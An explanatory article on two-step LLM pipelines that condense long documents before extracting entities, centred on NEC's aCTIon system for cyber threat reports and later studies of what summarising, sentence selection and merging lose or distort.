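# Two-Step LLM Pipelines for Extracting Information from Long Documents

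## What is a two-step pipeline, and which problems is it meant to solve?

A two-step pipeline uses a large language model (LLM) to extract particular facts from a long document. In the first step, the condensing pass, the model shortens the document by summarising it, selecting parts of it or deleting words. In the second, the extraction pass, the model reads the shortened text and lists the wanted facts, such as the drugs in a patient's record or the programs that intruders ran on a company's network. The second step can also include self-verification, in which the same model checks its list in a further call.

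In *Time for aCTIon*, Siracusano, Sanvito and colleagues (2023) timed security analysts at the technology company NEC, who took an average of four and a half hours to turn a published report on cyberattacks into structured records. The researchers built aCTIon, a two-step pipeline, to do much of this work. The models available at the time could process only about 3,000 words at once, and they sometimes produced names that did not appear in the text.

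Take an invented incident report:

> In March the group Grey Heron broke into the network of Norvik Ports, a harbour operator. An employee had opened a false invoice, which installed PaperLatch, a program that steals passwords. The attackers used those passwords to reach the company's servers, where they ran TinCourier to copy files out and SaltCrab to encrypt what remained. Two days later a small program, GlassMoth, erased the server logs. SaltCrab's ransom note resembles that of DuskLocker, which hit two shipping firms in 2021, but the investigators found no code in common.

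The task is to name the malware, or harmful software, that the attackers used against Norvik Ports. The four right answers are PaperLatch, TinCourier, SaltCrab and GlassMoth.

They are not hard to find in 87 words, but real reports are longer. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) found that the test inputs in four earlier extraction studies averaged between 18 and 106 words, while the 350 real reports in their own collection averaged 3,009. So suppose that the Norvik paragraph is the core of a 6,400-word report that also includes a history of Grey Heron, a comparison with rival gangs and several pages of technical detail.

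### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text as tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 words of English. By that rule, the Norvik paragraph is about 116 tokens and the full 6,400-word report is about 8,530. The paragraph probably has a few more, since coined names such as TinCourier tend to split into several tokens.

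The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one call. The document shares this window with the rest of the request and the model's reply, according to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs. If the input alone exceeds the window, the request returns an error.

Siracusano and colleagues had 4,000 tokens to divide among four things: the instructions, the definitions (what counts as malware, for instance), the document and the answer. With modest allowances for the other three, the budget for the Norvik report looks like this:

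| Part of the call | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 150 |
| Definition of malware, and the question | 150 |
| Room for the answer | 200 |
| Left for the document | 3,500 |
| Length of the full Norvik report | 8,530 |

The report is about 2.4 times too long. Trimming the instructions would not help, because the report alone would overflow the context window. It would also be too long under a more generous conversion rate. Siracusano and colleagues estimated that 4,000 tokens hold 3,000 to 3,500 words, and even at 3,500, 6,400 words come to about 7,300 tokens.

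Many reports did fit in the 3,500 tokens available, which hold about 2,600 words. The 204 reports in the NEC collection averaged 2,134 words, though the longest had 6,446. But the average report in the collection of Mezzi and colleagues would have filled the whole window by itself. Definitions of the categories used to classify a report can also fill the window. Analysts classify attackers' methods with the MITRE ATT&CK Matrix, a public catalogue of more than 190 techniques. At fifty tokens each, the definitions would take 9,500 tokens, not counting the report itself.

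The limit soon rose. OpenAI released a 16,000-token version of the same model that June (Willison, 2023, *Running OpenAI's large context models using llm*), and several of Anthropic's current models accept a million tokens.

### Extraction and its scores

Entity extraction means finding the named things of a certain kind in a text and listing them. In an older task, named-entity recognition, the goal is to find every such name. A program that labels DuskLocker as malware is correct by that standard, but the analyst doesn't want DuskLocker in the record because it played no part in the attack on Norvik Ports. Siracusano and colleagues also point out that a program scored on recognition earns ten points for spotting the same malware ten times, while the analyst needs the name only once.

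To score a list, researchers compare it with a gold annotation, a set of reference answers that experts have usually prepared. For the Norvik report the gold annotation holds the four programs named above. Suppose that a model returns five items: PaperLatch, TinCourier, SaltCrab, DuskLocker and HarbourLock. Three are correct (true positives, TP), two are wrong (false positives, FP), and one gold item, GlassMoth, is missing (a false negative, FN). Then:

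- Precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, is TP ÷ (TP + FP) = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60.
- Recall, the share of correct items that the model extracted, is TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

Researchers prefer F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to an ordinary average because it stays close to the lower of the two figures. If a program copied out all forty names in a report and only four were the ones wanted, its recall would be 1.00 and its precision 0.10. The ordinary average of those figures is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18.

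These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rules. If the model writes "Salt Crab" and the scorer requires identical spelling, a correct answer counts as both a false positive and a false negative, and the F1 of the list above drops from 0.67 to 0.44. Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, required exact matches apart from capitalization and acknowledged that this may understate how well their models did on medical texts. The choice of gold items matters even more. If the annotator had recorded only the main piece of malware, SaltCrab, the same five-item list would have a precision of 0.20, even though PaperLatch and TinCourier were clearly part of the attack. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, calls such cases gold-scope gaps and counts them separately from real mistakes.

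### Three kinds of error

DuskLocker and HarbourLock lower precision by the same amount, but they went wrong in different ways.

HarbourLock is an invented entity, meaning that the name does not appear in the document. Invented entities are one kind of hallucination. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) uses that word more broadly, for output that is factually incorrect, inconsistent, or unsupported by the supplied text or real-world knowledge. An invented entity may well exist in the world. If the model had answered WannaCry, a real piece of ransomware that spread across the globe in 2017, that would still be an invented entity because the Norvik report does not mention it.

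DuskLocker is a background mention, a name that appears in the document but isn't part of the attack. Threat reports contain many such names because, as Mezzi and colleagues explain, a report on one group's attack often also describes other groups that have used the same methods, and other methods that the group has used elsewhere. Siracusano and colleagues give the example of a report on the HelloXD ransomware that names LockBit 2.0 only because the criminals behind both negotiate over the same chat service. Qian describes the error as mistaking "mentioned" for "used".

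Omitting GlassMoth lowers recall instead of precision, and it is the hardest of the three errors to notice. A reader checking the list can search the report for HarbourLock and find nothing, or search for DuskLocker and find the sentence that rules it out. But GlassMoth isn't on the list, so the reader would have to reread the report to find it.

Qian sorts the items that models extract by asking three questions in order: whether the name appears in the text, whether it belongs to this event, and whether the stated relation is right. HarbourLock fails the first question and DuskLocker fails the second. The third is for subtler errors, such as crediting TinCourier with encrypting the files.

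### What each pass is for

The condensing pass deals with the small context window. The pipeline splits the full Norvik report into three chunks of about 2,850 tokens each, which the model processes in separate calls. If the model shortens every chunk to a fifth, each call needs about 3,400 tokens for the chunk and its summary, plus a line of instructions, which fits in the window. The three summaries total about 1,700 tokens, half the space available in the extraction call, so the model can look for malware in a single text that covers the whole report.

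Summarising is not strictly necessary to work within the window. The model could search each chunk for malware, and a program could join the three lists. But if a chunk contains only the comparison with DuskLocker, the model has little to help it tell background from attack. Siracusano and colleagues wanted their first step to filter the text as well as shorten it.

Filtering can remove relevant information as well as irrelevant information. Suppose the summary of the core paragraph reads: "Grey Heron entered the network of Norvik Ports with PaperLatch, copied files with TinCourier and encrypted the rest with SaltCrab." The summary omits DuskLocker, so the extraction pass cannot mistakenly extract that background mention. But it also omits GlassMoth, which should be extracted. Even a perfect extraction pass could find only three of the four relevant programs in this summary, so recall can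 be no higher than 0.75.

Verification is meant to catch entities that the model invented. A simpler precaution is to tell the model to use only the text it is given. Siracusano and colleagues did this, but they did not consider the instruction a strong guarantee, so they also checked the output. Gero and colleagues define self-verification as using several calls to the same model to verify its output and to ground each item, that is, to tie it to the passage that supports it. They assume that checking an output is often much easier than producing it. This is plausible for HarbourLock, because checking an item only requires answering a yes-or-no question about one name, while making the list requires searching a whole text for an unknown number of programs.

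The premise looks weaker for DuskLocker. Checking whether the report names DuskLocker would correctly return yes and leave the error in place. Checking whether the attackers used DuskLocker against Norvik Ports could remove the item, but this requires the same judgement that went wrong during extraction. Finding omissions requires a different prompt, to look for items missing from the list, and Gero and colleagues made that search a separate step.

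A small-window model that can't fit the full report into an extraction call can't fit it into a checking call either. It must therefore check its list against either the summary, where a mistake from the condensing pass looks like a fact, or the original, chunk by chunk.

When everything goes to plan with the Norvik report, the condensing pass drops DuskLocker and GlassMoth, the extraction pass returns PaperLatch, TinCourier, SaltCrab and HarbourLock, and the check removes HarbourLock. Precision rises from 0.60 to 1.00 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.86, while recall stays at 0.75.

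### Early history: summarising in stages

The condensing pass comes from earlier work on summarising books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens, on books that averaged more than 100,000 words. They cut each book into chunks, had the model summarise each chunk, then joined the summaries and summarised again. Each round usually shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, *Romeo and Juliet* went from 25,433 words to 5,809, then to 692, then to 116. The summaries often left out important details, and errors from the lower rounds accumulated in the higher ones. When the model was given one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* without the rest of the chapter, it summarised a request for a dance as a marriage proposal.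 Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, still warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations.

One of the 2021 experiments already had the structure of a two-step pipeline. Wu and colleagues gave a second model their summaries of books and film scripts, instead of the full texts, and had it answer questions about the stories. It scored 21 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, when it used the longer summaries from the next-to-last round, and 18 when it used the final ones. An earlier system that retrieved passages from the original texts had scored 32, but it used a different answering model, so summarising explains only an unknown part of the gap. Siracusano and colleagues, who cite Wu and colleagues for their own summarising step, had far shorter documents and found that one round of summarising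 was generally enough.

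## How did the aCTIon system of 2023 work, and what did its tests show?

Siracusano and colleagues built aCTIon to fill in records in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that security organisations use to share information about attacks. A STIX record lists entities, such as attackers, malware and victims, and the relations between them, such as which group uses which program. NEC's analysts already had some help from older software, but the researchers wanted a language model to draft the whole record, so that people would only have to review it.

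The running example in the aCTIon paper is *Exposing HelloXD Ransomware and x4k*, a report published in June 2022 by Daniel Bunce and Doel Santos of Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In about 3,700 words, it describes HelloXD, a program that encrypts its victims' files, and the hacker x4k, who probably wrote it. Its STIX record names x4k as the threat actor and HelloXD as the malware, and lists the attack techniques and technical traces such as internet addresses.

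LockBit 2.0 should be left out of the record, although the report mentions it twice, once in the remark about the shared chat service and once in describing a video in which x4k submits a LockBit 2.0 sample to a malware-testing system. Unit 42 adds that it does not believe x4k is related to LockBit 2.0 activity. Babuk should also be left out, because HelloXD's author copied Babuk's leaked source code but did not use Babuk itself in the attacks.

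According to Unit 42, the second version of HelloXD installs MicroBackdoor, a program that lets an attacker browse files and run commands on the victim's computer. Siracusano and colleagues count only LockBit 2.0 and Babuk as other malware in the report, and the record they describe lists only HelloXD. An analyst would have good grounds for adding MicroBackdoor, but the scoring would treat it as a false positive. This looks like one of the gold-scope gaps that Qian later separated from real mistakes.

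### The 204 reports

The test collection covers twelve months from February 2022 and includes reports from 62 publishers. At NEC, one group of analysts chose the reports, another extracted the records and a third reviewed them. Two researchers then labelled a public subset again, working from the original web pages. The final collection contains only the 204 reports on which the analysts and researchers all agreed.

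This agreement makes the gold annotation unusually reliable. It probably also makes the test easier than an analyst's ordinary work, since the reports that experts interpret differently tend to be the ambiguous ones.

Most records contain very few names. The average report lists 0.9 pieces of malware and 0.6 threat actors, compared with 21.8 attack techniques. A quarter of the records list no malware, and the rest average about 1.2 pieces (0.9 ÷ 0.75). The Norvik report, with four pieces, would be near the top of the range, since no record has more than five.

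### Extracting names, call by call

A parser first converts the web page to plain text, so the 24 images in the HelloXD report never reach the language model. The remaining 3,700 words come to about 4,900 tokens, too many for the 4,000-token window of gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model that Siracusano and colleagues used.

In the condensing pass, aCTIon splits the text into chunks of several sentences and asks the model for "a concise summary" of each. The prompt contains little else and does not mention malware, attackers or even security. It matches the standard summary prompt in LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, as reproduced in Supermodel Tools' *map_reduce_prompt.py*. The program then joins the summaries into one text.

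The extraction pass makes a separate call for each type of entity or relation. Each call contains the joined summary, a definition of that entity or relation, and a direct question, such as who or what the attack targets. For HelloXD, the right answer is Windows and Linux systems. The model had very likely seen definitions of malware during training, but the researchers supplied one anyway, following their rule that the model should use only the text it was given.

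In the last step, self-verification, the program calls the model again to confirm that the extracted entity or relation is present in the original text, and reports an error if it is not. Because the check uses the original text, it could in principle catch a name that appears in the summary but not in the original.

If the pipeline splits the HelloXD report into two chunks and each question gets one answer, it needs two LLM calls for summaries, three for the questions about malware, attacker and target, and at least three for the checks. The program exports the answers as a STIX record, which an analyst reviews.

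### Matching attack techniques

Techniques are harder to extract than names because a technique is a kind of behaviour, which a report can describe without using its official title. For example, one report in the paper describes how the group TA416 changed the encoding of its payload, the harmful code that it delivers. An analyst has to recognise this as technique T1027 in the MITRE catalogue, "Obfuscated Files or Information", even though the report's description shares hardly any words with the catalogue's definition, which is about making a file difficult to discover or analyse.

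The model could in theory compare every paragraph with every definition. Siracusano and colleagues worked out that ten paragraphs and 400 definitions would require 4,000 calls for a single report. They used embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

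cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Real embeddings are long, but the calculation is the same with two numbers. If a sentence from a report has the embedding (3, 4) and an example of obfuscation from the MITRE catalogue has (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If an example of an unrelated technique has the embedding (4, −3), its similarity to the sentence is (12 − 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0. aCTIon assigns a technique to the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by experiment and do not give its value. Lowering it would find more techniques but also produce more false matches.

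The first pass of this pipeline prepares the texts to compare in three ways. In verbatim selection, the model copies out passages relevant to the attacker's techniques, following a prompt almost identical to LangChain's *question_prompt_template*. In the key-facts method, the model describes the events of the attack step by step in its own words. In the third method, a program splits the report into single sentences without using a language model. The texts from all three methods go on to the comparison.

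A passage about PlugX, a piece of malware that encrypts its communications, best shows why the system rewords the report. The original spreads the relevant details, including a key and a network address, over several sentences, so no single sentence is a good match for the technique "Encrypted Channel". The key-facts method condensed these details into one sentence that the next step can match, which states that PlugX uses RC4 encryption to communicate with its command server.

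The fixed catalogue also prevents the model from inventing a technique. The model can still get a key fact wrong, which may lead the system to select a real technique that the attackers did not use.

### The scores

Siracusano and colleagues compared aCTIon with ten earlier tools. The best of these at extracting names was LADDER, which combines language models smaller than GPT-3.5 with handwritten filtering rules.

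| Wanted item | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 gain over LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 77% | 71% | 72% | more than 25 points |
| Threat actors | 84% | 78% | 80% | about 20 points |

The F1 for malware is 72%, lower than the 74% that the formula would give for a precision of 71% and a recall of 77%, because the researchers scored each report separately and then averaged the scores. There is about one right answer per report, so a report's score is often 0 or 1. The 72% therefore reflects a mix of complete successes and complete failures more than a typical result.

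All the tools found HelloXD in the HelloXD report. The earlier tools also listed LockBit 2.0 and x4k as malware, along with harmless software and services such as the chat program Tox, the compression tool UPX, YouTube and the virus scanner ClamAV. A tool that returned HelloXD and those six names would have a recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.14, giving an F1 of 0.25.

The gain over LADDER is large, but it does not measure the benefit of having two steps, because the task, the model and the method all changed at once. The earlier tools were mostly named-entity recognisers, trained on texts in which people had labelled individual words, and the new test penalised them for listing names they had been trained to find. They also ran on much weaker models. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) lists LADDER under fine-tuning (further training on examples of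 the task) and aCTIon under prompt engineering.

In a side experiment, Siracusano and colleagues added LADDER's filtering rules to three of the other tools. Precision rose because the rules removed irrelevant names, but recall fell because they also removed some correct ones. With the rules, one of those tools matched LADDER's F1 on malware.

To extract the target of an attack, a tool must identify a relation as well as a name. LADDER was the only earlier tool that could attempt this, and aCTIon's F1 was about 50 points higher. In a separate test, the researchers gave the model pairs of entities, mixing true relations with random false ones, and asked how each pair was related. They report an average recall of 73%, a precision of 88% and an F1 of 86%. These figures are inconsistent because F1 cannot exceed the mean of precision and recall, which is 80.5% here. Either one figure is a mistake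 or the averages cover different sets of reports.

The researchers tested technique extraction on only the 127 reports that do not list techniques by catalogue number, because a simple text search can find those numbers. aCTIon beat the best earlier tool, SecBERT, by about 10 points of F1. It suggested 25 techniques per report on average, with a precision of about 50%, so an analyst would have to delete roughly a dozen suggestions from each record. If these reports average about 22 techniques each, as the whole collection does, the analyst would also have to add nine or ten that aCTIon missed.

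Thirteen of the reports also existed in another language, such as Japanese. On those versions, aCTIon had an F1 of 75% for malware, 67% for threat actors and 46% for techniques. LADDER scored only 1% on techniques because its technique extraction handles only English. Thirteen reports are too few for a precise estimate, but they show a clear advantage for a model that already reads many languages.

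### What the condensing pass contributed

Siracusano and colleagues measured the effect of condensing with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and compares the results. Without the condensing pass, precision on malware fell and recall dropped slightly. The two versions performed about equally well on threat actors, which the researchers attributed to the small number that a report usually names.

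This is the paper's best evidence for the two-step design. Condensing could easily have lowered recall, as it did with GlassMoth in the Norvik example, but it did not on this test. The researchers conclude that the summaries lose no relevant information, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports.

The ablation is harder to interpret because it pooled two different comparisons. In the version without condensing, the model read a report whole if it fit in the window, as a report of average length does, and in separate chunks if it didn't. The summaries were therefore compared with the full text for some reports and with disconnected chunks for others. If the gain in precision came mainly from the longer reports, chunking may have caused the lower precision without summaries, because it cuts background mentions off from their context.

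The researchers could have settled this by giving the model each report whole. The longest was roughly 8,600 tokens, which would have fit in the 16,000-token version of gpt-3.5-turbo that OpenAI released the month before their paper appeared. At the price in OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), processing that report would have cost less than three cents per question. Qian's later tests used segments of up to 40,000 tokens, long enough to hold any of the 204 reports without splitting.

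The test was also poorly suited to detecting losses. A report that yields one piece of malware is usually about that malware and repeats its name throughout. HelloXD appears in every section of Unit 42's report, so a summariser would have to omit it from many chunks to lose it. A program mentioned only once, such as GlassMoth in the Norvik report, is much easier to lose, but the gold annotation contains few such names. Unchanged recall therefore shows that the summaries kept the main subject, but is weak evidence that they kept details.

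The same fact may explain why precision rose even though the summary prompt never mentions malware. A general summary keeps what a text covers at length and drops asides, and most of the background mentions in these reports are in asides. Treating prominence as a sign of relevance works for HelloXD, but it would fail on a report that gives three pages to a famous rival's malware and one sentence to the program the attackers used.

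With techniques, where a report has about 22 right answers instead of one, the researchers did not use plain summaries at all. They tested their methods of preparing the text in different combinations:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Verbatim selection alone | Precision above 67%, but few techniques and low recall |
| Key facts alone | 14.4 techniques per report; F1 equal to SecBERT's |
| Verbatim selection and key facts | Better than either alone |
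| Both, plus single sentences | The final system, with the highest recall of all the tools compared |

Verbatim selection missed techniques that the reports only imply, and the key-facts method recovered some of them. The final system also includes every sentence of the original report, so it can still find a technique that both of the model's condensed versions leave out. The technique scores therefore do not measure how much information the condensed versions lost. The researchers also did not test plain summaries on this task. The pipeline in *Towards Effective Identification of Attack Techniques in Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports* (2025) does summarise reports with GPT-3.5 before it looks for techniques.

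NEC later moved away from general summaries. *Automated Generation of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kakumaru, Takahashi, Katsuse et al., 2024) describes a successor in which the analyst states what to look for, such as the economic impact of an attack, and the model selects only the relevant passages. Neighbouring chunks overlap by a couple of sentences to preserve context at the boundaries. The team, which includes several of aCTIon's developers, now condenses documents because a model may ignore important information in a long input, and no longer cites the size of the context window as the reason. They report that a junior analyst's work on a document fell from about two hours to one, but they give no precision or recall, so the effect of replacing the summaries remains unknown.

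### The check that found no errors

Siracusano and colleagues write that the self-verification step reported no errors in their tests. Elsewhere in the paper, they report two cases (0.9%) in which an extracted name was absent from the text, which implies a total of about 220 names. The wording leaves it unclear whether there were two cases in total or two each for malware and threat actors.

The researchers do not reconcile the two statements. The model may have confirmed two names that it should have rejected, which would mean it caught no errors in a very small sample. The names may instead have been variant spellings, which an exact search would miss and a model could rightly accept. The figures may also come from different runs.

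A self-verification step that reports no errors removes nothing from the list. The researchers never ran the pipeline without this step, but if it reported no errors during the scored runs, leaving it out would not have changed any score. The 72% and 80% are in effect the results of condensing and extraction alone, and are not evidence that self-verification improves a pipeline.

There were many errors for a better check to find. Precision was 71%, so on average more than a quarter of the extracted malware was wrong, yet almost none of the names were invented. Most of the errors must therefore have involved names that do appear in the reports. A check that only tests whether a name is present misses these errors, as with DuskLocker in the Norvik report.

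The researchers also don't explain how the model checked a name against an original that was too long for its context window. If it used the obvious method, checking each chunk and accepting the name if it was found in any of them, every additional chunk would raise the chance of accepting a name that wasn't in the document. If the model wrongly confirms an absent name with probability *p* in each call, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one wrong confirmation in *n* chunks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that is about 10% for two chunks and 23% for five. A plain text search for the name would avoid this problem because it doesn't need a model or a context window.

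Siracusano and colleagues kept an analyst's review at the end of the process and named hallucinations as the main obstacle to full automation. They judged that aCTIon's precision and recall, between 60% and 90% for most entities, already matched an analyst's performance, though they based this on experience, not a test. Extraction had taken about three of the four and a half hours that NEC's analysts spent on a report, so even a very good draft would leave them with about an hour and a half of other work. Lekssays, Sencar and Yu (2025), in *From Text to Actionable Intelligence*, gave people a larger role. Their tool for the same task divides reports by section instead of condensing them, and a person can correct its output after each step, before mistakes carry over to the next.

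## What is lost or distorted when a model condenses a document?

aCTIon's ablation found no loss of recall from condensing, but most of its reports were about one piece of malware and repeated the name throughout. Later studies looked for losses that such a test would miss, such as names that occur once, dates, numbers, and the qualifications around a claim. They also compared several ways of shortening a text.

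A model can summarise the text in its own words. A program can instead copy out the most relevant sentences, delete single words that carry little information, or convert the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers like the embeddings in aCTIon. These invented results show how each method could go wrong on the end of the Norvik report, where GlassMoth erases the server logs and SaltCrab's ransom note resembles DuskLocker's, although the investigators found no code in common:

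| Method | Possible result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | "The attackers then covered their tracks. SaltCrab resembles DuskLocker." | GlassMoth is missing, and so is the finding that sets DuskLocker apart |
| Copying sentences | "Two days later a small program, GlassMoth, erased the server logs." | The wording is exact, but the reader can't tell whose logs these were |
| Deleting words | "GlassMoth erased server logs. SaltCrab note resembles DuskLocker, investigators found code common." | Without "no", the last clause means the opposite |
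| Vectors | A list of numbers | Nobody can read it to see what is missing |

### The recall ceiling

Suppose that 200 entities in a set of reports belong in the record. If 190 of them survive the condensing pass and the extraction pass finds 171 of those, recall is 171 ÷ 200, or 85.5%. In general:

recall = share that survives condensing × share of the survivors that extraction finds

If the condensed text keeps 95% of the names and the extraction model finds 90% of those, the pipeline finds 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the names. Even a perfect extraction model could find at most 95%, unless it guessed names that the condensed text left out.

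Condensing can also raise the share of surviving entities that the model finds, because it removes distracting material. Suppose 95% of the entities survive condensing. If a model would find 82% of the entities in the full text but 90% of the survivors in the condensed text, the pipeline finds more overall, at 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90). If the model would already find 90% in the full text, it would have to find 94.7% of the survivors (0.90 ÷ 0.95) for the pipeline to match that.

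*RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026) shows both gains and losses. In its experiment, language models filled in records from 20 documents on US state rules for PFAS, a large class of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. The models read either the whole document, the ten 256-token chunks that best matched a search prompt, or the chunks that another language model had classified as relevant.

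| Text the model read | F1 for identifying regulations | Score for the details of each regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Chunks found by search | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Chunks chosen by a language model | 0.88 | 0.71 |

With the search results, the model was better at telling the regulations apart but slightly worse at filling in their details. The gain amounts to only about two of the 46 regulations in the documents. Both condensing methods kept most of the text that defines PFAS, but lost more of the passages that give a document's date, status and reference. Circi and colleagues suggest this is because condensing favours passages about PFAS, and these details often appear elsewhere.

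Information can also disappear before the condensing pass, when a program converts the original file to text. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list the requirements marked in red or highlighted in 76 policy documents. With a converter that preserved the formatting, F1 was 0.69. Docling, a common converter, kept every word but discarded the colour the model needed to identify the marked requirements. F1 was then 0.15, and the model wrongly listed unmarked requirements about four times as often. The task depended on formatting, so the drop is larger than an ordinary extraction task would show.

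### Summaries drop details and caveats

*RECON* (2025) describes a system that condenses search results before a model answers questions from them. Of 100 condensed samples checked, 14 had lost information needed to answer the question, including names, dates and measurements. One summary shortened "hit points or health points" and dropped the "or". Such losses often do little harm in that system because the model can rephrase its query and search again, but a pipeline that reads one summary only once cannot do this.

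In longer summaries, models also omit more than they invent. In *Gavel* (2026), a test on legal cases of up to 512,000 tokens, precision was consistently higher than recall. For the longest cases, every model wrote much shorter summaries than the human experts did.

A summary can also keep a fact but drop its qualification. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, studied 300 sections of quarterly filings in which large US companies discuss their results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. GPT-5.4-mini cut each text to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. Two other models then read either the original or the bullets and estimated whether the company's shares would fall, stay level or rise in the next quarter.

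For the filings, replacing the original with the bullets changed the most likely answer in 31.5% of cases. Rereading the original changed it in 7.0%, so most of the difference came from the summary. A model then split the filings into single facts and labeled them. Caveats, comparisons and similar facts, which help a reader interpret the main results, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. Adding the missing ones back restored the original answer in 37% of the cases where it had changed. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored it in 16% to 19%.

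In one call, Lockheed Martin's managers described Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as an opportunity they could not yet quantify. One summary listed it as part of "the main new upside" and left out a warning that older programmes might still cause problems. The summary presents a possibility as an expectation, even though it contains no invented names or figures.

The problem came partly from the prompt, which required exactly one fact in each bullet and so left little room for caveats. When Lee and colleagues instead asked for the comparisons and caveats that give each point its meaning, the share of changed answers for the filings fell to 21.2%. For the calls it fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had an agent compare two models' summaries with the source and choose the better one. The share for the filings then fell to 19.5%,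 which is not clearly better than with the improved prompt alone.

The Norvik example cuts the text to a fifth, which is much less severe than cutting it to 4%, and its task is entity extraction rather than predicting share prices. But extraction also depends on qualifications. If a summary of the Norvik report keeps only DuskLocker's resemblance to SaltCrab, the extraction pass has less evidence that DuskLocker is background, and precision may fall.

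### Merging summaries

A very long document may need several rounds of summarising, and the losses compound. If each round keeps 95% of the names we want to extract, three rounds keep 0.95³, or about 86%. A model that sees only the summaries cannot check them against the source.

*Improving Faithfulness of Large Language Models in Summarization* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2024) gives an example from an article about Albert Einstein. In one partial summary, he wins the Nobel Prize for philosophy of science. In the next, he wins it, correctly, for the law of the photoelectric effect. The article mentions his influence on philosophy shortly after the prize, and the first summary combined the two.

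Li and colleagues used overlapping chunks, so that the model summarised each passage several times. Their method grouped similar sentences from these summaries and kept the version that occurred most often. On 100 biomedical papers, this raised GPT-3.5's score on an automatic test of factual consistency from 67 to 82. The method also discards statements that appear in too few of the summaries. This suits a general summary, but it could easily remove a program like GlassMoth that appears only once in the source.

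Ou and Lapata went back to the source instead. They summarised court cases and novels of more than 100,000 tokens with Llama 3.1, in chunks of 8,000 tokens. For each chunk, their system produced a summary and also selected passages of similar length from the original. In the next round, the model merged either the summaries with the passages beside them as evidence, or the passages alone. The researchers checked the results by hand for one novel:

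| Material the model merged | Correct claims | Claims that contradict the book | Claims absent from the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Summaries with source passages | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Source passages only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

The figures in the first two rows are consistent with summaries of 22 claims each, with 13 and 16 correct, so the gap may be only three claims. A larger automatic comparison supports the same ranking. Plain merging scored 42.2 out of 100 against expert summaries of 194 novels, merging with passages scored 45.6, and passages alone scored 23.5.

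Passages did poorly on their own because each tends to describe a single event at length, while a summary of the same size can cover several. The final summaries dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. In extraction, such details could be exactly what the user wants, but Ou and Lapata did not test that. Source passages also cannot restore everything, because the system chooses passages for later rounds from those it has already selected. A sentence it passes over in the first round does not return.

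### Copying sentences

Copying whole sentences keeps names and figures exactly as the source gives them. *EFFCOMP* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for question answering. One small model ranks the documents by relevance to the question and keeps the best ten. Another marks each sentence in those ten as keep or discard.

The researchers first trained the sentence selector to keep sentences that contain the answer. They then rewarded it when a larger model could answer correctly from the selection, with a bonus for brevity. The second stage matters because some questions need a linking sentence that doesn't contain the answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document, the selector kept 76% of the supporting sentences after the first stage and 91% after both.

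That is still a substantial loss if a fact depends on two sentences. If the losses are independent, both sentences survive in about 83% of cases (0.91²). An extraction pipeline has the same problem when a program's name is in one sentence and the attackers' use of it is described in another.

Even so, the shorter text sometimes led to better answers. Google's Gemma 2 9B answered 36.3% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with about a fortieth of the original text, compared with 34.6% with all of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 28.0% to 45.0% on 500 of the questions. But Gemma's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 25.0% on another set of multi-document questions, so removing distracting text did not always make up for the lost evidence.

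Tungsununtham and colleagues also compared EFFCOMP with two systems that write summaries, CompAct and Recomp. Three language models judged whether the original documents fully supported each condensed text. The table gives the share that they judged not fully supported:

| Judge | EFFCOMP (copies sentences) | CompAct (summarises) | Recomp (summarises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 14% | 19% | 54% |
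| GPT-4.1 nano | 38% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23% | 33% | 50% |
| Average | 25% | 34% | 53% |

The 25% for EFFCOMP is odd, because its output consists of sentences copied from those same documents. Some of these sentences may mislead out of context, for instance when "he" seems to refer to someone else. But the judge GPT-4.1 nano found outright contradictions in 38% of the copied texts and Gemini in under 3%, so much of the 25% is probably the judges' error. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, since all three judges put the systems in the same order.

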